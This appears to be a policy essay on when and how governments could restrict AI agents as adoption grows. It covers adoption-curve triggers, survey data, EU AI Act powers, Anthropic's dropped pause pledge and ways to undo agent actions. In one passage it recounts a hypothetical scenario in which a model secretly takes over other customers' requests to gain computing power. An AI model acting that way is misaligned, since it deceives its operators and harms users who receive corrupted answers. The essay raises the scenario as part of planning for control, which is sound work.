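New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest curve of this kind, the logistic curve, is easiest to handle in odds. The odds of adoption are the share of firms that use agents divided by the share that don't, so at 60% adoption they are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. On a logistic curve the odds grow at a constant rate, like money earning compound interest. If that rate is *r* per year, the odds are multiplied by e^(*rL*) during a response time of *L* years. Adoption will be exactly at the ceiling when the restriction takes effect if

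odds at the trigger × e^(*rL*) = odds at the ceiling

and therefore

odds at the trigger = odds at the ceiling × e^(−*rL*)

To turn odds back into a share of firms, divide them by one plus the odds. The growth rate comes from two readings of the signal:

*r* = ln(later odds / earlier odds) / years between the readings

Faster growth or a slower response lowers the trigger. If adoption isn't growing, the trigger equals the ceiling. By the same reasoning, the time left before adoption reaches the ceiling is ln(odds at the ceiling / odds today) / *r*, which a planner can compare with the response time.

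### Large firms that are scaling agents

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of companies, which covers their progress with agents. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 27% said in 2025 that their organisation had gone beyond experiments and pilots and was scaling agents in at least one business function. In 2026 the share was 40%.

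The odds rose from 0.37 to 0.67. If the surveys were a year apart, *r* is ln(0.67/0.37), or about 0.59. With an illustrative ceiling of 60% and a response time of 18 months, the odds at the trigger are 1.5 × e^(−0.59 × 1.5) = 0.62, which is an adoption level of 38%, and large firms had already passed that level.

McKinsey ran the first survey from 25 June to 29 July 2025 and the second from 4 May to 8 June 2026, so their midpoints are about ten months apart. Using that interval instead of a full year raises *r* to 0.69 and lowers every trigger.

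| Response time | Trigger if the surveys were 12 months apart | Trigger with the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 52% |
| 12 months | 45% | 43% |
| 18 months | 38% | 35% |
| 24 months | 32% | 28% |

Each extra month of response time lowers the trigger by more than a percentage point. With the true gap, large firms would reach 60% about 14 months after the 2026 survey, so in May it was already too late to start any response that takes longer than that. The Pentagon took about seven months for implementation alone, and a response of that length would put the trigger at 50%.

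The formula can also give the adoption level for an early warning. If officials need a year to prepare a restriction and another six months to decide on it and carry it out, the early warning should come 18 months before the ceiling, at 35% adoption, and the trigger six months before it, at 52%.

These percentages are rough, because two survey readings can't determine an adoption curve precisely. The 2026 figure comes from 595 respondents. If the 2025 group was about as large, and both were random samples, the 95% range for *r* would be roughly 0.4 to 1.0. The trigger for an 18-month response could then be anywhere from 26% to 45%. If it was 26%, large firms had passed it before the first survey, and if it was 45%, they still had a few months before reaching it.

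The shape of the curve is also an assumption. A logistic curve that ends at 100% implies that every large firm will eventually scale agents. If only 70% ever do, a logistic curve through the same two readings puts the 18-month trigger at 43%. A straight line puts it at 37%.

Disagreement about the ceiling changes the trigger just as much. With a ceiling of 50%, the 18-month trigger falls from 35% to 26%, and with a ceiling of 70% it rises to 45%. Better surveys would narrow the range for *r*, but they can't determine how much disruption a government should be willing to accept.

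### The same calculation with a different signal

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share that said yes at 17.3% in the survey covering 3 to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% in the one covering 21 September to 4 October 2026. Between those surveys, the odds of a business saying yes grew at a continuous rate of about 0.50 a year.

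This series counts any use of AI, so it is a poor proxy for the use of agents. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had been through its training programme, and 86% of them used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18% of the AI users had agents.

Larger firms also differ from the average. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Census figures by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to around 40% in October. The table applies the same 60% ceiling and 18-month response time to four signals.

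| Signal | Latest level | Growth rate *r* | Trigger | Already passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 40% | 0.69 | 35% | Yes |
| US firms with 250 or more employees using AI (Willison) | About 40% | About 0.65 | 36% | Yes |
| All US firms using AI (Kent Applied) | 24.6% | 0.50 | 41% | No |
| Smaller firms scaling agents (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 22% | About 0 | 60% | No |

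A government that tracked how many large firms were scaling agents should have acted by about the end of January 2026, while one that tracked how many US firms of any size were using AI would wait until the spring of 2028.

Most of this gap comes from using the same ceiling for different signals. If growth continues as before, large firms will reach 60% in about July 2027, when the Census share for all firms will be about 33%. The equivalent ceiling for the Census share is therefore 33%, which puts the trigger for an 18-month response at 19%. US firms had passed that by early May 2026, when the share was 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). With a separate ceiling for each signal, an 18-month response is already late by both measures.

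The Census series also shows how quickly a fitted growth rate can go out of date. The odds grew at about 0.4 a year from November to early May and at more than 0.6 a year from then until October, so a planner who fitted the curve in May would have set the trigger too high.

Other surveys give very different levels of adoption for roughly the same months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms were using AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. A law that set a trigger at "40% adoption" would be almost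 meaningless unless it also named the survey, the question and the way of counting.

### Why a fixed response time sets the trigger too high

The formula treats *L* as a constant, but implementation probably takes longer as agents spread. More firms have to act, and they compete for the same engineers and clerks. More firms also ask for exemptions or go to court, and each firm comes to depend more on its agents.

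McKinsey's survey hints at how this could happen. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some piece of software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Such a firm has no outside supplier to maintain that software if it loses its agents. Among the 6% of respondents whose organisations gained most from AI, nearly three-quarters said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows around it, up from 55% a year earlier. The survey did not cover how long it would take to undo any of this, so the link to slower withdrawal is an inference.

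Suppose detection and decision take six months, and implementation takes three months for every ten points of adoption when the trigger fires. A planner who runs a trial at 10% adoption will measure a response time of nine months. With *r* at 0.69 and a ceiling of 60%, the formula then puts the trigger at 47%. But when adoption reaches 47%, implementation takes 14 months and the whole response takes 20. By the time the restriction takes effect, adoption is at 74%.

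To correct for this, the planner can calculate the response time at 47%, use it in the formula to get a new trigger, and repeat until the trigger stops changing. It settles at 36%, with a response time of about 17 months. Officials would still be carrying out the restriction as adoption approached 60%, so a cautious planner might use the 24-month response time at 60% instead. That lowers the trigger to 28%.

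The figure of three months per ten points is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. Even so, if officials measure their response time when few firms have agents, they will probably underestimate how long a response will take once more firms have them, so the trigger will fire too late.

### How the calculation can fail

When data is old, the whole response time can pass before anyone notices that adoption has reached the trigger. McKinsey runs its survey once a year and published the 2026 results about three months after collecting the answers. If adoption among large firms passes a trigger just after one survey, nobody will know for about 15 months. At a growth rate of 0.69, adoption would go from 40% to 61% in that time, and officials would learn that it had passed the trigger only after it had also passed the ceiling. The Census Bureau publishes much faster. Willison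 notes that it released results on 22 October for the period ending on 4 October. His chart averages six surveys at a time, which makes the trend easier to see but delays it by about five weeks.

A signal can also move because the survey question changed. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) explains that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. A trigger set at 15% would have fired because of the new wording alone.

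In October 2026, following an order from President Trump, the bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though the data don't show that the new name was the cause. The share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that gave a definite answer it rose from about 27% to about 28%. A planner can't tell from these two surveys whether adoption went up or down. A law with an adoption trigger should specify in advance what happens when the wording changes, for example by requiring the old and new questions to run side by side for a few months.

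Adoption itself can also jump. The logistic curve assumes that firms decide one by one, but a software supplier can switch on an agent for all its customers in a single update. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 54% of the small businesses that used AI were using features built into other software, such as the agents in the accounting program QuickBooks, according to The Tribune. A jump from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a planner can leave room for one such jump by dividing the odds at the trigger by 1.5. For an 18-month response, that lowers the trigger from 35% to 26%.

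Announcing a trigger might even cause the jump in adoption, because firms that expect existing users to be exempt could hurry to adopt agents before the restriction. Flood triggers don't have this problem, since announcing one doesn't affect the sea level. Firms could also describe their agents as ordinary software in the survey. A government can reduce the rush by announcing that early adopters won't be exempt. It can't keep the trigger secret for long if firms need notice to prepare.

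Most of these signals also don't measure how deeply firms depend on agents. McKinsey's 40% includes every large organisation that is scaling agents in at least one function. Among organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% were scaling agents in any single function. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86% of small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Firms that McKinsey already counts could hand over payments, customer service and payroll to agents over the next two years without changing the 40% figure. Withdrawing agents would become much more disruptive while the signal stayed below the trigger. A second trigger could be based on the share of firms that couldn't pay their suppliers if they had to go a week without agents.

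The response time is the least certain number in the calculation because no government is known to have tested one, and planning for an average response time can be a mistake. Suppose officials think a restriction is equally likely to take 6 or 30 months, and they set the trigger at 35% based on the 18-month average. If it takes 30 months, adoption will be at 75% when the restriction takes effect. If it takes 6, they will have acted a year earlier than necessary, and firms will have lost a year of the agents' work. A planner who thinks the first mistake is much worse should use a figure close to 30 months, which puts the trigger at about 21%.

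## Choosing a response that still works once agents are in wide use

A planner who doesn't want to act as early as 21% adoption can look for a restriction that takes effect faster or requires less of firms. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for restricting AI models already in use, argues that a developer should be able to block some users or admit only approved ones, limit how often people use a model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The proposal draws heavily on a list of safety controls by Shevlane and colleagues.

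They wanted this range because they feared companies would be less willing to shut a model down once many products depended on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before much other software relied on either. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) later included these corrections in a wider security programme and stressed that they need continuous monitoring and thresholds set in advance.

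The proposal covers only models whose developers control access to them. A strict limit on hosted agents may push some firms towards agents built on models that anyone can download. Those agents are even harder to restrict, because nobody can recall the models.

### What each response asks of firms

The timings in this table are rough judgements, and assume that officials have already prepared the response.

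| Response | Risk it reduces | Dependence it disturbs | How soon it takes effect | How firms evade it or it wears away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt new deployments | Harm that grows with the number of agents | None at present users; other firms must change their plans | Days to weeks | Firms adopt early to beat the halt, or call a new agent an upgrade |
| Cap growth | The same, more gradually | Firms that planned to expand | Weeks, once officials can count use | Firms split their accounts or give each agent more work |
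| Narrow permissions | Particular actions, such as large payments | Processes that use the lost permission | Days if the supplier enforces it, months if each firm must | Other software carries out what the agent drafts |
| Require human approval | Serious single errors | Processes too fast or too large for people to check | Weeks to months | People approve without reading |
| Withdraw in stages, with exemptions | All risks from the uses withdrawn so far | One group of users at a time | Months to years | Firms seek waivers and miss deadlines |
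| Withdraw fully | All risks from the agents covered | Everything that relies on them | Hours for a hosted model | Firms switch to downloadable models or hide their use |

At the refund desk, where agents settle 9,000 requests a week, a halt would require no extra clerks. A cap at 9,000 would require none at first, but the shop would need five for every 1,000 requests a week above that. If a tenth of the agents' refunds were above £100, removing the agents' permission to pay those would require about five more clerks. If clerks had to approve every refund and each could check 1,000 a week, the shop would need nine more. Full withdrawal would require 45.

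The nine clerks who approve refunds would have less than two and a half minutes for each one, and nearly all the refunds would be correct. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which people who get too many false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. Approval requests could easily have the same effect. The clerks would also get less practice at settling refunds themselves, so they might become worse at spotting mistakes. The shop could check for this by adding some wrong refunds on purpose each week and counting how many the clerks catch.

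Withdrawing in stages is much cheaper than withdrawing at once. If the agents kept working until the new clerks had learned the job, no refunds would be late. The shop's control cost would fall from £896,250 to £228,000, plus the clerks' wages while they trained. But for four months or more, the agents would go on paying refunds, including any wrong ones of the kind that led to the withdrawal.

Exemptions also leave some of the risk in place. In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to get more computing power. When customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential users. Those users keep getting corrupted answers, about 15% of the total, until staff shut the model down. In another scenario, the developer refuses to exempt anyone because attackers could break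 into the exempt accounts. Users with the best case for an exemption, such as emergency services, may also be the ones a faulty agent could hurt most.

### Why limits on new uses stay affordable longest

A halt on new deployments requires no change from firms that have already reorganised their work around agents. Firms without agents lose a future benefit but keep their clerks. In the country with 1,000 online shops, a halt at 40% adoption would hold back 600 shops, while withdrawal would require the shops using agents to hire 12,000 clerks from outside. At 80% adoption, a halt would hold back only 200 shops, but withdrawal would require 24,000 clerks, 6,000 more than the labour market could supply in time.

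As adoption rises, a halt on new adoption becomes less disruptive but also less useful. At 80% adoption, it leaves 800 shops' agents running with whatever faults they have. A halt works best against harms that grow with the number of agents, such as errors that agents from thousands of firms pass to one another. If every agent has the same fault, officials would do better to narrow the agents' permissions.

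The risk can even grow during a halt, because firms that already have agents may give them more work. The order should therefore treat any new task or permission at these firms as a new deployment. A halt also protects these firms from competitors that want to adopt agents, so they may defend it after the reason for it has gone.

A halt can allow time for a stronger response. With a ceiling of 60% and an 18-month response, the trigger for large firms had to be at 35%. If a halt took effect after three months and stopped all growth, the trigger could be at 56%. If the halt only halved the growth rate, the trigger could be at 45%.

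### How regulators have worked round the dilemma

Edward Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes two ways regulators have coped with risks they did not understand well. In nuclear power and aviation, nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a disaster, so engineers and regulators built several layers of protection into equipment, procedures and training. This was feasible because technically competent organisations ran a limited number of facilities or used standard designs, and because hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules in principle.

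Scientists took another approach in the 1970s, when some feared that newly combined DNA could create dangerous organisms. They paused the research while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Public funding gave the authorities a lot of control over the research, and the scientists mostly knew one another. Parson admits that when so little is known, a good outcome may just be luck.

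Agents only partly fit these cases. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so precautions they build in, such as permission limits and logs, can reach many users. But thousands of firms decide what the agents do, and many people oppose any new rules. Parson expects controls on how people use a technology to be harder to enforce than controls on the technology itself, and suggests studying past attempts to limit harm from firearms.

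He also describes how researchers easily got around clumsy legal bans on cloning and stem-cell research as their methods advanced. A rule about "AI agents" could fail the same way if suppliers renamed their products. It would be safer to regulate what the software can do, such as making a payment without a person's approval.

Parson concludes that if regulators act on weak knowledge, they must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect their controls as they learn more. He would delegate more of these decisions to technical bodies and accepts that this raises questions about accountability and democratic legitimacy.

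### Preparing the response before the trigger

A government can do much of the work while adoption is still below the trigger:

- It can pass the law that authorises the restriction. If it waits, the time the legislature takes becomes part of the response time.
- It can draft the order and test its definitions on real products. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 for foreigners, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.
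- It can list the affected users and what they would fall back on, whether an older model, ordinary software or people.
- It can decide who qualifies for an exemption before firms start asking for one.
- It can set an expiry date for the restriction.

If this work cut the response time from 18 months to nine, the trigger for large firms would rise from 35% to 47%.

Suppliers have to prepare as well. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow the developer to restrict a model in an emergency, because a developer that has guaranteed continuous service could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon. They also want developers to settle refund terms in advance, rehearse their plans and decide who can act when senior managers are unavailable. In the scenario about stolen computing power, for example, the head of the security team orders the shutdown because the chief executive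 is asleep.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union now has some of this legal authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

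The Commission can use several powers, each with its own legal test:

- It can demand information to check whether a provider is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as a preliminary step.
- Its AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the European AI Board. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so if the information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
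- It can ask a provider to reduce a risk if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This test comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*.
- Under the same article, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article adds no separate test for this step. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers binding.

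The European Commission can act faster in an emergency. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and must find on first examination that the provider has broken the Act. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The provider gets at least 21 days to respond before any fine.

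High adoption does not break the Act, so an adoption trigger alone couldn't justify interim measures. If agents from many companies caused harm by reacting badly to one another, it might be hard to show that any one provider had broken a rule. The Commission could still investigate the risk and ask for mitigation, but that would take longer.

Withdrawing a model is also a blunt way to restrict agents, because it affects every product built on the model. The AI Office can supervise some agents more directly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a recent amendment gave the office sole responsibility for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions, including systems used in the courts or by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise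 most agents that companies build on another company's model. Restricting refund agents throughout the EU could therefore require many national authorities to act at about the same time.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety and monitoring, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. The Commission does not appear to have restricted a model yet, so nobody knows how long that would take.

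### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A trigger is useful only if those responsible act on it when doing so requires a major sacrifice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one of the best-known tests of this. Under the policy, the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. If it couldn't do so in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

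Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant so far. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
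- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive did not think unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

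The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Anthropic responds that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels, although it could have kept the pledge and defined the safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet.

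Anthropic did keep the less demanding part of its commitment. It introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost, and took precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. It dropped the promised pause before having to carry it out. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company's promise is weakest where keeping it would be hardest, especially if the company can rewrite the promise on its own. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy again, to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

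The new policy relies on public goals that Anthropic grades itself against, regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. The company can still choose to slow down, as it did in November when it delayed training its next model. But that delay didn't take a working product away from any customer, so it doesn't show what the company would do with a model that millions of people relied on.

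A legal trigger for agents would avoid some of these problems. Adoption is easier to measure than the ability to help make a biological weapon, and a law can bind competitors in the same country. A legislature could still repeal the trigger, but it would have to do so in public, where opponents could object.

### Automatic, discretionary and provisional triggers

Under a discretionary trigger, officials look at the signal and decide whether to act. By then, firms that depend on agents have a strong reason to ask for delay. Suppose officials plan a six-month response for large firms and set the trigger at 52%, so that the restriction takes effect when adoption reaches the 60% ceiling. If lobbying delays the decision by six months, adoption will be at about 68% when the restriction takes effect.

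An automatic trigger starts the response without a new decision. Nuclear power stations shut down automatically when sensors detect certain faults, because people would react too slowly. Adoption rises over months, so speed matters less here, but O'Brien and colleagues also recommend automatic triggers when a developer wants to be sure it keeps to the thresholds it has promised. They recommend keeping manual triggers as well, for dangers the thresholds miss and cases that need careful thought.

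Automatic triggers can misfire, as one based on the Census survey might have done when the question changed. Firms could also game them by reporting their agents as ordinary software. A government could require two separate signals, such as a survey and billing records, to cross their thresholds before it acts. Suppose each signal has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real crossing, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both would cut the chance of a false alarm to 1% but raise the chance of a miss to 36%. Acting on either would give a 19% chance of a false alarm and a 4% chance of a miss. Acting on either is probably better for a response that causes little disruption and is easy to lift, such as a short halt. A false alarm that led to withdrawal would be much more disruptive.

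Governments can also make discretionary triggers harder to block by giving several people the power to pull them. O'Brien and colleagues use the example of Toyota, which let any worker on a production line stop it. If a labour inspectorate, a financial regulator and a cybersecurity agency could each halt new deployments in their own fields, an industry trying to prevent a halt would have to persuade all three. This would reduce delay, but an overcautious agency could stop useful work.

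A provisional restriction begins automatically and lapses after a fixed period unless officials confirm it. Pauses in drug trials begin in a similar way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatments were responsible. But those trials stayed paused until somebody approved a restart, and one AstraZeneca trial needed approval from regulators in five countries. A restriction on agents that worked this way could last for years if officials avoided the decision. The EU's interim measures carry a similar risk, because the implementing regulation sets no expiry date for them.

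Letting a restriction lapse has the opposite weakness, because firms that oppose it can end it by delaying the renewal decision past the deadline. A law could require officials to publish a decision and their reasons before the deadline. It could also allow one extension if firms withheld data officials needed.

A 90-day period might suit a halt, a cap or a limit on permissions, but it suits withdrawal poorly. The refund desk would need 18 weeks to get back to 90% of its normal volume. If it expected a withdrawal to lapse in week 13, it would have little reason to hire anybody, and late refunds would pile up. Withdrawal therefore needs a confirmed decision. A planner could let the adoption trigger start a 90-day halt, giving officials time to decide whether to withdraw agents already in use. If the trigger had gone off in error, firms waiting to adopt agents would be delayed by about three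 months.

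## Making agent actions possible to undo

A 90-day halt stops firms from deploying more agents, but it doesn't reverse what existing agents have already done. If the refund desk took 17 weeks to withdraw faulty agents, the agents could meanwhile settle up to 153,000 more requests, and somebody would then have to find the wrong refunds and recover the money. The harm would depend partly on how many of the agents' actions people could reverse. In Collingridge's terms, easy reversal makes a decision less sensitive to error.

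In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to agents built on language models. They argue that people find it hard to check an agent's code before it runs and much easier to judge the result. They therefore propose letting the agent act and giving the user a way to undo what it did. They compare judging the result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but concede that checking the process may be better for an audit report.

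When an action can't be undone, the paper recommends "damage confinement", which means limiting the agent's permissions so that the user can tolerate the worst outcome. For example, a user might let an agent order a pizza, which could go to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank account. The paper describes a design and gives no test results.

### Three classes of action

| Class | Example | What remains after the undo |
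|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | An edit to a file with a saved earlier version | Nothing in the file itself |
| Compensable | A payment, followed by a refund | Fees, delay and two entries on a bank statement |
| Irreversible | A password sent to an outsider, or an email someone has read | The disclosure itself, though the firm can change the password |

A single task often includes some actions that can be fully undone, some that can be partly undone, and some that can't be undone at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The airline will refund the flight, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can take back the confirmation email.

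Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Deleting an email may be irreversible, but the user can get it back if the software copies it first. Even an exact reversal restores only what the agent changed. If an agent enters the wrong salary in a file and a payroll program uses it before anyone restores the file, the firm will still have paid the wrong amount.

### How to reverse an action or hold it back

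The simplest mechanism is a snapshot, a copy of a file or database that software saves before the agent starts and restores if the work goes wrong. Patil and colleagues do this for files with Git, a program that keeps earlier versions. They also offer a method that needs no saved copy, in which a language model writes a command meant to reverse the agent's command. The software can try out both commands in a test environment first, but this doesn't guarantee that the reversal will work. To reverse "send a Slack message", for example, the command may have to specify how many messages to delete.

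Restoring a saved copy is probably more reliable than having a model write the undo. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tests both methods on changes to an agent's own instructions. When the researchers restored a saved copy, the agent returned to its earlier behavior, within a margin of one task in 20. When they hid the old instructions and had a model write the undo, the agent did not. They tried only three model-written undos, all much alike, and none of them reversed an action in the outside world.

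With staging, the agent edits a copy, and the software replaces the original only after the work passes a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes staging a whole task at once, because steps that look harmless one by one can do harm together. In its example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares to post the summary in a company chat. Reading logs and posting updates are both routine, but the post could give away the key.

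Emails and payments change things outside the firm, so the software has to delay them rather than undo them. It queues an email, tells the agent that the email is queued, and sends it once the rest of the task has passed its checks. A fixed waiting period can also help. If the refund desk held every payment for 24 hours, about 1,300 would be waiting at any time, and the shop could cancel them all if it discovered a fault. But the wait is useful only if somebody looks for faults during it, and some actions can't wait. An agent booking a holiday may need the hotel's answer before it can choose a flight.

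The firm can prepare a compensating transaction for each step, which is an action that offsets the step after it has taken effect, such as a cancellation for a booking. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting actions in reverse order. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for databases in 1987 and called it a saga. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for agents. SagaLLM works out the offsetting actions while it plans the task. STRATUS records its agents' actions, and a separate agent undoes them in reverse order.

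Undoing agents' actions requires a record of who did what. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier that passes to every system the task touches. The software could then find and reverse all of one task's changes, even if they are spread over a database, a folder of files and a web service. Without an identifier, undoing one agent's work could erase another's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, so that anyone an agent harms knows whom to ask for a remedy. The identity could stay private unless someone needed it for a legal claim.

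### A refund that fails at the third step

Suppose a customer called Ann Lee asks the refund desk for £80, and the agent opens the record of a different Ann Lee. It does three things:

1. It marks the second woman's order as refunded.
2. It pays her £80.
3. It sends her an email that quotes the first woman's complaint. The connection drops before the mail service confirms the email, so the agent gets an error message.

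The agent now can't tell whether the email went out. If it restarts the task, it may pay another £80. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that retrying helps when the agent planned badly, but repeats the action when the first attempt worked. The agent should check whether the mail service has a record of sending the email. It may have to check more than once, because a service's records can lag behind its actions.

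The error leads a clerk to look at the case and notice the mix-up. The shop then works backwards through the agent's actions. If the email is still in the mail service's queue, the shop can cancel it. If the second Ann Lee has read it, the shop can only apologise to both women. To recover the £80, it has to ask the bank or the customer, who may refuse.

If the second Ann Lee changed her address this morning, restoring yesterday's saved copy of her customer record would erase the new address. The shop should reverse only the refund entry. *DART* (2026) deals with undoing one step while keeping later work that others rely on, and concludes that saved copies are necessary but not sufficient.

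Staging could have prevented nearly all of this. The agent would have edited a draft of the record and put the payment and the email in a queue. Before releasing any of these, the software would have compared the order number in the request with the one in the record, found that they differed, and discarded everything. But the shop has to think of that check itself, and without it the software would have released all three mistakes.

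Staging also can't guarantee that the payment and the email both go through. If the shop releases the payment and the mail service then fails, the customer has her money but no email. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and say that no software on the agent's side can prevent it, because the bank and the mail service would have to coordinate. The shop should at least release the payment first, because it can send a missing email later but can't retract one about a payment that never happened.

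### How well the mechanisms work in tests

Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar case. Their agent had to send an email at the end of a task, but an earlier problem, such as a failed tool or outdated information, meant the email should not go out. They tested each method 500 times.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
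| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds emails until the task is complete | 0 |

Compensation did badly because it starts after the email has been sent. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but only after the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. The 300 is probably the most useful number for a firm, because it shows how much depends on whoever sorts the tools into classes. If that person labels the email tool as reversible, the software won't hold its emails back.

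Atomix had a smaller advantage in a test of ordinary recovery. The researchers gave agents customer-service tasks for an online shop and made each tool call fail 30% of the time, a rate chosen to stress the system rather than match real failure rates. Agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restarting from a checkpoint did almost as well, at 16 of 30, while the other methods reached between 0% and 7%. A firm whose agents only edit files and databases may therefore need only checkpoints.

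Agents struggle with lost confirmations like the one from the mail service. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with the confirmation missing. Agents succeeded in 84% of the normal runs. In the tasks they could do normally, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When they simply retried after an error, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

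A well-known remedy is an idempotency key, a code that the agent attaches to a request so that a service receiving it twice acts only once. With these keys, recovery rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a bank transfer. The services in most of the 12 tasks ignored the keys, so the overall gain was only 11 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The main study used two small open models in simulated systems, so the percentages may not hold for the best current agents. However, a further test with commercial models found the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

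Chen and colleagues compared how fully different methods restore a computer after an agent's mistake. Their own system, Cordon, left no differences in the files, took about four milliseconds, and let the work resume in all 15 trials. A standard Git command left a median of 73 differences, and the work could not resume in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up removed the leftover files, but the work still failed to resume in three trials because Git had not restored file permissions. People who rely on Git to undo an agent's actions would benefit from checking what it fails to restore.

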